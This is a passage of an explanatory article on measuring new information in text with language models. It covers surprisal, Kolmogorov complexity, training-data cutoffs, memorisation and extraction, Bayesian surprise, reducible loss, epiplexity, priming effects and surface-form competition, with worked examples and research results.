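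A fact can also be in the training data and still be new to the model in practice. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) compares famous books with relatively obscure works, on the assumption that the obscure ones appear too rarely in training for a model to memorise them. So "a tannery" might have had a surprisal of several bits even if a volunteer had put the newsletter online.

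### The shortest program that produces one text from another

In theory, new information can be measured without a scoring model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If x is a copy of y, the program only has to print its input, so K(x | y) is tiny. For the museum's reply about its reopening, the program could copy "east wing" from the question but would have to contain the date.

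Shannon's entropy describes a source of messages, while Kolmogorov complexity, K, describes a single message. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates the difference with a source that can send only two messages. Each transmission carries at most 1 bit in Shannon's sense, but the messages could be two long books with an enormous K. Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the expected K of a source's messages is roughly its entropy. K also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a book but perhaps not for a ten-token answer.

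No program can compute K. The obvious method is to run every program in order of length until one prints x, but some programs never stop, and there is no general way to identify them in advance. Every other method fails too. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K for any string. Someone could then write a slightly longer program, of perhaps 1,001,000 bits, that goes through all possible strings, computes K for each one and prints the first whose K is at least two million. By the definition of K, no program shorter than two million bits can print that string, but this one would, so the program that computes K can't exist. The conditional version, K(x | y), can't be computed either, since K(x) is the case where y is empty.

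K can still be approached from above, as *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) notes. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), and a shorter program gives a better limit, though there is no general way of knowing when the limit can't go any lower. A language model supplies one such program. Arithmetic coding turns x into a file about as long as its surprisal, and the model can decode the file. So, for a model M,

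K(x | y) ≤ S(x | y) + K(M) + a small constant

where S(x | y) is the surprisal of x after the model has read y, and K(M) is the cost of describing the model itself. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) counts both costs in this way. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops K(M) by treating the model, its tokenizer and the coder as things that everyone has agreed on beforehand.

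K(M) makes a large difference to the bound. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits, while the tannery answer takes 10 bits. The full bound is therefore useless for a single answer, and in practice people leave K(M) out. They then estimate the length of the shortest program that produces the response from the prompt and the model together, so the measure depends on the model's training, which it was supposed to avoid.

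The estimate can also be far too high. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. A million such digits have a very low K, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce them. But if the generator is good, no practical predictor can do noticeably better than chance, so the surprisal under any language model would be close to the maximum.

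K doesn't solve the problem of noise either. Long strings far outnumber short programs, so almost no long string can be produced by a program much shorter than itself. Fewer than one random string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The ten random tokens in the earlier example had a surprisal of about 166 bits, and their K is almost certainly about the same, so they would also score higher on K than any sensible answer.

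### Text from after the training data ends

Every surprisal depends on the model's training data, so surprisal can be used to estimate how recent a model's knowledge is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and scored them with several open models. They called the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

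Three of the models had trained only on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, deliberately repeated three times. As expected, their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from older versions picked up by web crawls. A correction that an editor made in 2022 could therefore have been in the training data and still have had higher perplexity than the mistake it replaced.

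The perplexity method is an unreliable way to find the last date in a model's training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 13 models and found that it missed by 2.71 years on average. The paper's own method missed by only 0.85 years. It gave the model phrases like "In 2022 there", with different years, and looked for the point where verbs like "was" became less likely than verbs like "will". For OLMo2-7B, the training data ran to December 2023, but the perplexity method gave September 2018. The comparison is a little unfair, since Cheng and colleagues were looking for the version of Wikipedia that a model matched best, and most of what is on the web is old. But it does show that the month of lowest perplexity doesn't separate what a model knows from what is new to it.

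*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from different years. Their loss, or average surprisal, was lowest on text from around the same year as their training data. It rose for both older and newer text, but faster for newer text. So a passage can look unfamiliar to a model because it is too old or too recent.

Models trained only on historical text clearly show the difference between what is new to a model and what is new to the world, because events after their training cutoff are already history to today's readers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English from 1700 to 1913 and scored short descriptions of 2,344 events, dated from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal per byte began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern Llama model's scores were fairly flat. The blog post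 *Introducing talkie* reports a similar rise for a model trained on text from before 1931, using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*.

The cutoff in these experiments is not entirely sharp, because texts written after it can describe earlier events. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books written before 1840 and tested it on official annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals record a dynasty year by year, both before and after the cutoff. To allow for some passages being harder than others, Liu divided the model's surprisal by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same comparison gave about 1.00 for four modern models.

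But this figure had been climbing gradually since the 1770s, and the climb sped up in the 1820s, well before the cutoff. Liu attributes this to the court chronicles that make up most of the training data on this dynasty, which end in 1820. Liu then trained a smaller model with the later court records added, which increased the training text by only 2.7%. The comparison between later and earlier events fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two smaller models' scores diverged in the 1820s, where the extra records begin. The figure therefore depends on which sources were in the training data, and a cutoff date is only a rough guide to that.

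### Text the model has memorised

Memorisation can give a text low perplexity even when the writing is original. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) scored a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy of the model's predictions averaged 0.11 bits per token, and the average surprisal of the actual text was lower still, so its perplexity was below 1.1.

A very low perplexity is, on its own, poor evidence that a text was in the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 with each of three methods and looked for ones that copied the training data word for word. Many samples with low perplexity were just repetitive, such as the same phrase over and over, or the numbers from 1 to 100.

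So they looked for text that GPT-2 predicted easily but that a smaller GPT-2 predicted poorly or zlib compressed poorly. The smaller model has less room to memorise, and zlib, an ordinary compression program, is good at spotting repetition. They inspected 100 samples for each combination of methods, and the table shows how many were memorised.

| How they ranked the samples | Plain sampling | More varied sampling | Starting from scraps of web text |
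|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Low perplexity relative to the small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Low perplexity relative to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports 604 memorised samples among 1,800 candidates across all the methods it tested. GPT-2's developers helped to check them against the original training data. Some of the samples included people's names and phone numbers.

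Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the comparison on a firmer footing by defining memorisation with conditional Kolmogorov complexity and estimating it with surprisal. They count the bits that a reference model needs for a text and subtract the bits needed when the target model is available as well:

memorised bits = −log₂ P_ref(x) + log₂ max(P_target(x), P_ref(x))

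If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the target model needs 15, the target has memorised 45 bits. If both need 15, the target has memorised no bits, because the sentence was predictable anyway. For example, if a training text gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model that can do arithmetic can assign the answer a high probability without having memorised it.

They then trained models on random bits, where there is nothing to learn except the data itself, and found that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text comes to around 7 terabytes. Most of it can't have been memorised. They expect that for most modern models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average document was in the training data. A text that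 the model read once among trillions of tokens may therefore look no older than one it never read, and the dramatic cases tend to be texts like *Alice*, which the web contains many times over. (There are exceptions: Carlini and colleagues extracted some strings that appeared in just one document.)

More recent work has focused on the choice of comparison. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a claim of memorisation needs a baseline of similar text that wasn't in the training data. When the open model OLMo 2 32B continued passages from Wikipedia, it reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. The matches on unseen passages come from predictability alone. *TRAP* (2026) points out that the choice of reference model can decide the result. Developers often train a general model further on a specialised task.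 Compared with a general model that hasn't learned the task, a model that has learned it well will seem to have memorised passages it never read.

### From high perplexity to new information

The claim that high conditional perplexity means new information is an argument with unstated premises. It needs at least these four:

1. The scoring model already has the background knowledge that readers have.
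2. The model makes proper use of the context.
3. The text is not random.
4. The surprise comes from what the text says, and not from how it says it.

Even if they all hold, they show at most that the information is new to the context and the model. They would also hold for the tannery, which has been on record since 1911 and so is not new to the world.

The experiments with historical models show how badly the background premise can fail, and it fails more mildly for any model that scores text from after its training. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) scored only papers published after each model's cutoff. This is a sensible way to exclude memorised papers, but the model also lacks whatever the field learned between the cutoff and the paper. Using a model with an earlier cutoff reduces the risk of memorisation but widens this gap in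 its knowledge.

One remedy is to add the missing background to the prompt, but this works only if the model uses it. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models what the current year was, using 351 years. When asked directly for the current year, the models answered correctly 94.6% of the time. But the stated year had little effect on their choice of verb tense. After "In 2022 there", their choice between past and future tense matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases. A sentence could therefore fit the prompt perfectly and still have high surprisal because of patterns learned in training.

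The context premise can also fail in a way that hides novelty. In a copying task the prompt contains the whole answer, so any departure from it is new to the context. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, a model that copies one long enough string correctly and with high confidence must copy some other string incorrectly, with a log-perplexity close to zero for the wrong answer. The paper also tests for this behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

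Randomness is hard to exclude because whether something is random depends on what the observer knows. An encrypted message is noise to everyone without the key. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated software passwords, file paths and hashes, which take many bits to predict and from which a model learns almost nothing. In principle, a freshly generated password is new in all three senses. It would get a high score, which would be right if the score were meant to measure only whether anyone had come across it before. Noise can also get a low score if the model has memorised it. Among Carlini and colleagues' 604 memorised samples, 35 contained long strings of random-looking characters, which GPT-2 could reproduce because they had been in its training data.

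Liu's experiments bear on the last premise because they separate content from style, which is rarely possible. Besides the smaller model trained on books from before 1840, Liu trained one on the same collection without its Qing dynasty (1644–1911) books. Neither model had any information about events after 1840, but the one without the Qing books had 17% higher surprisal on the annals for those years. Liu attributes this to its unfamiliarity with Qing official prose. Since the events were equally new to both models, the extra surprisal gives no information about them.

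Luo and colleagues found that style affected results on a test where models choose the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene. Removing the questions about modern topics made almost no difference. Rewriting the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s raised the 1913 model's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%. The test measured accuracy, not perplexity, but style probably affects surprisal too. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) finds that word frequency tracks the novelty of metaphors better than surprisal does, even though that novelty is in the language itself.

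## Surprise that teaches and surprise that does not

Suppose a website gives a new user a password of twelve characters, each drawn at random from a set of 64. Even a model that knows how the website makes passwords can only give each character a probability of 1/64. If each character is one token, the password has 6 bits of surprisal per token, 72 bits in total, and a perplexity of 64. No source with 64 symbols can be harder to predict. Yet someone who reads the password learns only that password, and nothing that would help predict the next user's. A page of a chemistry textbook would probably have a much lower perplexity and teach the reader much more.

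### Bayesian surprise

Surprisal measures how unlikely an outcome was. A different quantity measures how much the outcome changes what an observer believes. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), define it for an observer who has several hypotheses about the world and gives each hypothesis M a probability P(M). When some data D arrive, Bayes' theorem turns these old beliefs into new ones:

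P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

Bayesian surprise(D) = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero when the data leave every belief where it was. (Itti and Baldi proposed a unit for it, the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of a hypothesis's probability. In what follows it is simply in bits.)

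Two coins show the difference from surprisal. One is known to be fair. The other is a trick coin, equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Someone flips each coin, and both land heads.

| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the first flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surprisal of the first flip | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Beliefs before the flip | certainly fair | two-headed 1/2, two-tailed 1/2 |
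| Beliefs after the flip | certainly fair | certainly two-headed |
| Bayesian surprise | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Surprisal of heads on the second flip | 1 bit | 0 bits |

For the trick coin, the probability of "two-headed" doubles from 1/2 to 1, so the formula gives 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The hypothesis whose probability has dropped to zero adds nothing. After the first flip of the trick coin, you can predict every later flip, whereas the first flip of the fair coin doesn't help you predict the second. The characters of a random password don't help you predict one another either.

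An outcome can also be very unlikely and still teach nothing, if it is equally unlikely under every hypothesis. Itti and Baldi make this point against methods that look for outliers. *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, a study of how people revise their guesses, provides a good example. Subjects saw a shape and heard a tone, and then won or lost some money.

A "good" shape or tone signalled a win and a "bad" one a loss. At any moment, only the shapes or only the tones predicted the outcome, with 90% reliability, and subjects had to work out which.

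Suppose a subject thinks shapes and tones are equally likely to be what counts. A good shape and a good tone appear together, and the subject loses. That had a 10% chance whichever one counts, so the loss has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and a Bayesian surprise of zero. On another trial, a good shape appears with a bad tone, and the subject loses again. This loss had a 50% chance, so its surprisal is only 1 bit, but the subject learns from it. The probability that tones count rises from 50% to 90%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits.

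Itti and Baldi tested their measure, Bayesian surprise, by tracking the eyes of eight people watching 50 video clips and comparing six ways of predicting the 10,192 eye movements. Bayesian surprise, computed from simple features such as colour and motion, predicted them best. It scored nearly 20% higher than a measure of visual outliers and 60% higher than local entropy, and 72% of the movements went to places with more surprise than average. Randomly coloured pixels show why entropy did worse, since they stay unpredictable but soon stop being surprising. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses the same case as the "snow-screen paradox", after the static on an untuned television. Viewers do learn from the first frame of static that the signal has gone. These results support the definition as an account of visual attention, but leave open how well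 it describes reading.

### Splitting surprisal in two

Bayesian surprise is in fact a part of surprisal. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives the relation, which in bits is

−log₂ P(D) = Bayesian surprise(D) + U(D)

where U(D) = −Σ P(M | D) × log₂ P(D | M). This second part is the surprisal that the data would still have for someone who knew which hypothesis was right, averaged over the new beliefs.

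The proof takes two steps. Bayes' theorem can be rearranged to give P(D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(M | D), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ P(D) = log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ] − log₂ P(D | M)

This equation holds for every hypothesis, and its left side is the same number for each one. Averaging the right side over the new beliefs therefore gives the same number. The averages of the two terms on the right are Bayesian surprise and U.

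A third coin has some of each part. It is either fair or two-headed, at even odds, so heads has a probability of 3/4.

| Outcome | Probability | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Remaining part, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 0.415 | 0.082 | 0.333 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

Tails carries 2 bits of surprise. One bit comes from learning that the coin is fair, and the other from the ordinary unpredictability of a fair coin.

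The bottom row can be worked out before anyone flips the coin. The average surprisal is the entropy of the prediction. The average of U is the entropy that would remain if someone revealed which coin it was: 1 bit if it is fair, 0 bits if it is two-headed, and so 0.5 bits on average. The difference is the expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(D) − Σ P(M) × H(D | M)

This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis. It is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits for the third coin, 1 − 1 = 0 for the fair coin, 1 − 0 = 1 for the trick coin and 72 − 72 = 0 for the password. The same calculation can pick a prompt template without using the right answers.

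How much a text teaches depends on which hypotheses the reader is considering. The password teaches zero bits under one set of hypotheses, but a burglar trying to get into the account starts with 64¹² possible passwords, and reading the password shifts the burglar's beliefs by all 72 bits.

Perplexity can't separate surprise that teaches from surprise that doesn't, because it depends only on P(D), which is already averaged over the hypotheses. On the first flip, the fair coin and the trick coin both have a perplexity of 2 and the same predictive entropy. The second flip distinguishes them. In a language model, a probability of 1/250 for "3 May" could mean that the date is arbitrary, or that the model lacks a fact, such as when the museum's new exhibition opened, that would also help it predict other things. The equivalent of the second flip for text is to let a model learn from a passage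 and see what else it then predicts better, or to use another model that has already learned more.

### Subtracting the loss of a reference model

People who train models have a practical reason to separate the two kinds of surprise, since time spent on unlearnable data is wasted. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) showed, mostly with models that label images, that choosing the examples with the highest loss can be a poor way to select training data. The loss is the surprisal of the labelled answer under the model in training. In data from the web, many high-loss examples have the wrong label, and others are oddities that will rarely turn up again.

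They wanted the example that would most reduce the model's loss on other data, which they had held back from training. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' theorem gives a shortcut:

reducible loss = loss of the current model on the example − loss on it of a model that has also learned the held-back data

This works because pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so an example would save as many bits on the held-back data as the held-back data save on the example. In practice, Mindermann and colleagues replaced the second model with a small reference model trained only on the held-back data. Some invented numbers illustrate the subtraction.

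| Training example | Loss of current model | Loss of reference model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat labelled "cat", like thousands before it | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A cat labelled "lorry" | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A very unusual photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| A common kind of coat that the current model hasn't learned yet | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The wrong label has the highest loss, but no amount of other data would help to predict it. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) describes reducible loss as a measure of the information gained by training on an example. Reducible loss can be negative because the reference model may be worse than the current one.

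In one test, Mindermann and colleagues scrambled 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs. A model trained on randomly chosen examples reached 85% accuracy, and one trained on the examples with the highest reducible loss reached 91%. Using either term of the reducible loss alone did worse than random selection. Training on the examples with the highest loss gave 28%, and training on those the reference model found easiest gave 62%. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million labelled pictures from the web, selection by reducible loss reached 69% accuracy after 2 passes through the data, while random selection needed 30 passes. The reference model was only 62% accurate.

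These figures measure passes through the data, not time. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of extra computation: training the reference model, running it over the whole training set, and scoring the candidates for each batch. Mindermann and colleagues calculate that on Clothing-1M their method still needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection. The method worked even though its shortcuts make its score only a loose approximation of the theoretical one. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those of a version that is much closer to the exact formula but takes more computation.

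In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single tokens in language model training. They continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, started high and fell for 26%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%. So of the tokens that started with a high loss, about three in ten still had one at the end. Only further training showed which of these initially surprising tokens the model could learn.

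To tell in advance which surprising tokens a model can learn from, Lin and colleagues subtracted a reference model's loss on each token from the loss of the model being trained, and trained only on the 60% of tokens where the difference was largest. The resulting model averaged 38.1 on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on every token. With Mistral-7B, a larger model, training on 70% of the tokens raised the average from 55.8 to 66.2.

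Part of this gain probably comes from the choice of reference data. Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully selected mathematics, including problems written by GPT models. A token can therefore score highly because it is learnable or because it resembles that material. Without curated data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, replaced the separate reference model with an earlier version of the model being trained, and favoured tokens on which the model has since improved. At the start the two versions are identical, so the choice is nearly random. Qin and colleagues also argue that a difference in loss can't show whether a token matters, since common words with little meaning may score about the same as words essential to the task. They therefore add a second score, based on how strongly the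 model attends to the prompt when processing each response token. The combination beat training on all tokens by up to 4.3%, and earlier token-selection methods by up to 2.8%.

### Epiplexity: how much structure a learner can extract

Reducible loss depends on someone's choice of reference data. The measure that Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), requires only a limit on computation. Consider all the programs that can assign a probability to a dataset X within a time limit T. Among them, find the program P* with the smallest total of

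length of P in bits + expected surprisal of X under P

The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, which describes the patterns in the data. The time-bounded entropy of X is the surprisal that remains under P*, and it measures everything that the patterns don't predict.

For a million random passwords, the best program is a line or two that gives every character the same probability, and nearly all the bits are surprisal. For a phrase repeated a million times, the program is also very short, but there is hardly any surprisal. Both datasets therefore have an epiplexity close to zero. A large collection of English prose has a higher epiplexity because a long program that captures grammar and many facts reduces the surprisal by more bits than the program itself takes up.

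The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which have very low Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time, these numbers have almost maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Passwords generated by software therefore count as noise, as they do for any real reader.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training run. For each training token, they subtract the finished model's loss from the loss just before the model trained on that token. The sum of these differences is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Here are three invented loss curves, in bits per token, for six successive blocks of 1,000 tokens.

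| Data | Loss in each block | Final loss | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passwords | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 bits |
| One repeated phrase | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6,000 bits |
| Prose | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 10,000 bits |

For simplicity, the estimate applies the final loss to every block. The passwords have the highest final perplexity and the repeated phrase the lowest, but the prose has the most structure to learn. The gap between the prose and the phrase would widen with longer training, because the model has nothing more to learn from the phrase.

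Finzi and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be a bound. In their stricter method, a "student" model learns from text generated by a "teacher" model, and the estimate is the divergence between the two, summed over training. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

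Their first experiment used simple rules that update each cell in a row of 64, either on or off, based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which makes a repeating pattern, the loss fell to its final level almost at once. Under rule 30, which looks random, it didn't fall at all. Under rule 54, which produces moving shapes that interact, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally short to write down, so the length of the program that generated the data doesn't determine how much a model can learn from that data.

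In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. The games were the same, but working out the position from the moves is routine, while guessing the moves from the position is hard. The position-first format had higher remaining surprisal and higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the one trained on the position-first format was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. The model learned more from the data that were harder to predict, although the passwords show that this doesn't hold in general.

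In samples of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, epiplexity made up only a tiny fraction of the total bits. A trained model's perplexity measures the unpredictability that remains, so it indicates very little about how much the model had to learn to reach that level.

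Epiplexity depends on the learner, as perplexity depends on the scoring model. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more computation on rule 54, epiplexity first rose. Past a certain amount of computation, a model that could work through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had found the simple rule, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

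Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) write in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that hardly anyone had tested whether epiplexity predicts usefulness. They trained a separate small model on each of five kinds of text: scientific papers, computer code, web pages, medical papers and Wikipedia. The estimated epiplexity of the text had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tests it hadn't trained for. With five data points, this result is only suggestive (p = 0.05).

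Su and colleagues then used predicted gains in epiplexity to decide, during training, how much of each kind of text to use next. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.2% for ordinary sampling and 42.8% for an earlier selection method. With a model a tenth of that size, their method scored 39.5%, ordinary sampling 38.7% and the earlier method 39.4%, so the improvement over the earlier method almost disappeared.

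Neither estimate works for a single answer, because both need a training run on a large body of data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither gives a signal that takes little compute, even for one batch of training examples. Epiplexity can help rank datasets, but it can't show whether the ten tokens about the museum's east wing taught anyone anything.

### What surprising text does to a model trained on it

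Researchers can directly test what one surprising text does to a model by training the model on it and looking at what changes. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, did this with 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. They chose twelve keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods, including "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "haggis". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 110 texts for each keyword. The texts ranged from true facts and dull stories through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words, and the keyword usually came at the end. One example is the claim that people most often associate joy with vermilion.

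The researchers inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, where it took the place of one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Before and after, they measured the probability of the keyword in two places. One was the text itself, which shows whether the model had memorised it. The other was a set of unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand is". They called the spread to unrelated openings priming:

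priming score = average over openings of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that opening contributes 100, the ratio of the two probabilities. After training on the text about joy, the model started to use "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for openings on other themes.

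Sun and colleagues then tested eight measures that could be taken before training to see which best predicted the priming score. These included the text's length, how easy it was to read, and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text, so the surprisal of one well-chosen token was a better guide than the average over the whole text. Priming followed when that probability was below about one in a thousand, a surprisal of about 10 bits, and there was very little above that. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Because 110 texts shared each keyword, it can't come just from some keywords being rarer than others.

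The relationship showed after the model had seen the text only three times, in a run where the text appeared once in every 20 batches. Putting the text in the prompt instead, without changing the model's parameters, produced a much weaker relationship, though it was still visible for some keywords. So surprising text in a prompt doesn't necessarily affect a model the way it would in training.

The cause is unknown. One plausible explanation is that the model must change more to memorise an unlikely keyword. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 removes about 17 bits of surprisal, while raising it from 0.1 removes about 3. If this were the full explanation, priming and memorisation should grow together during training. They did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

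Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For a text stating that a ripe banana is vermilion, the "stepping-stone" version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate word. The other is to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the model's parameters. In both cases the model still memorised the original text.

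| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

The rewriting was tested only on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But other kinds of rewriting, tested in PaLM 2, reduced priming less, which suggests that the keyword's surprisal matters. So the effect depends partly on how a text words its claim, since the banana is vermilion in both versions.

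These experiments suggest that surprisal is a useful predictor of how much a text will change a model, but not that it measures how much the model will learn. Bayesian surprise assumes an observer who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem, so that beliefs move only as far as the evidence justifies. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. A model that begins to describe sand as vermilion after training on a story about joy has changed a great deal, but the story is no evidence about the colour of sand, and the model now predicts text about sand worse than before.

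## Wording, word frequency and length

There are many ways to report one fact, and a scoring model gives each of them its own probability. Suppose a model has read the museum's press release, and someone asks when the east wing reopened. The model gives a total probability of 0.9 to answers that mean 3 May, but divides it equally among nine phrasings, including "3 May", "May 3rd" and "on the third day of May". The other 0.1 goes to a single wrong answer, "in April". (The numbers are again invented.)

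| Answer | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, in any phrasing | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 3 May, in one particular phrasing | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| "in April" | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |

The right date has almost no surprisal, but each way of writing it has as much as the mistake. The 3.3 bits are the sum of 0.15 bits for the meaning and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for choosing one phrasing out of nine. Someone who only wants to know the date gains nothing from the 3.17 bits. A scoring model yields only the sum, because it assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, not to meanings. (Semantic entropy, a measure that groups possible answers by meaning, is one way round this.)

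### Phrasings that compete for probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is one exact way of writing something. They studied multiple-choice tests in which a program scores every option after the question and picks the most probable. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability that goes to "bathtub" is no longer available for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. Another question asks which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

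Their remedy uses pointwise mutual information, the saving in bits between two scoring passes. They don't score the option entirely alone in the second pass, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 give poor estimates for fragments with nothing before them. Instead they put a short neutral lead-in before it, such as "the answer is:", and compute

score = log₂ P(option | question) − log₂ P(option | lead-in)

"U.S. of A." is unlikely after any question, so correcting for how likely an answer is in general removes most of its disadvantage. This correction often, but not always, improved the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four of the tests.

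| Test | Most probable option | Highest average per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between phrasings can change the answer only if the probability outside the list of options is at least as large as the gap between the top two. Suppose the top two options get 0.55 and 0.2, the others get 0.05 between them, and the remaining 0.2 goes to strings that aren't on the list. Even if all of those strings were other ways of writing the runner-up, it would reach only 0.4 and still lose.

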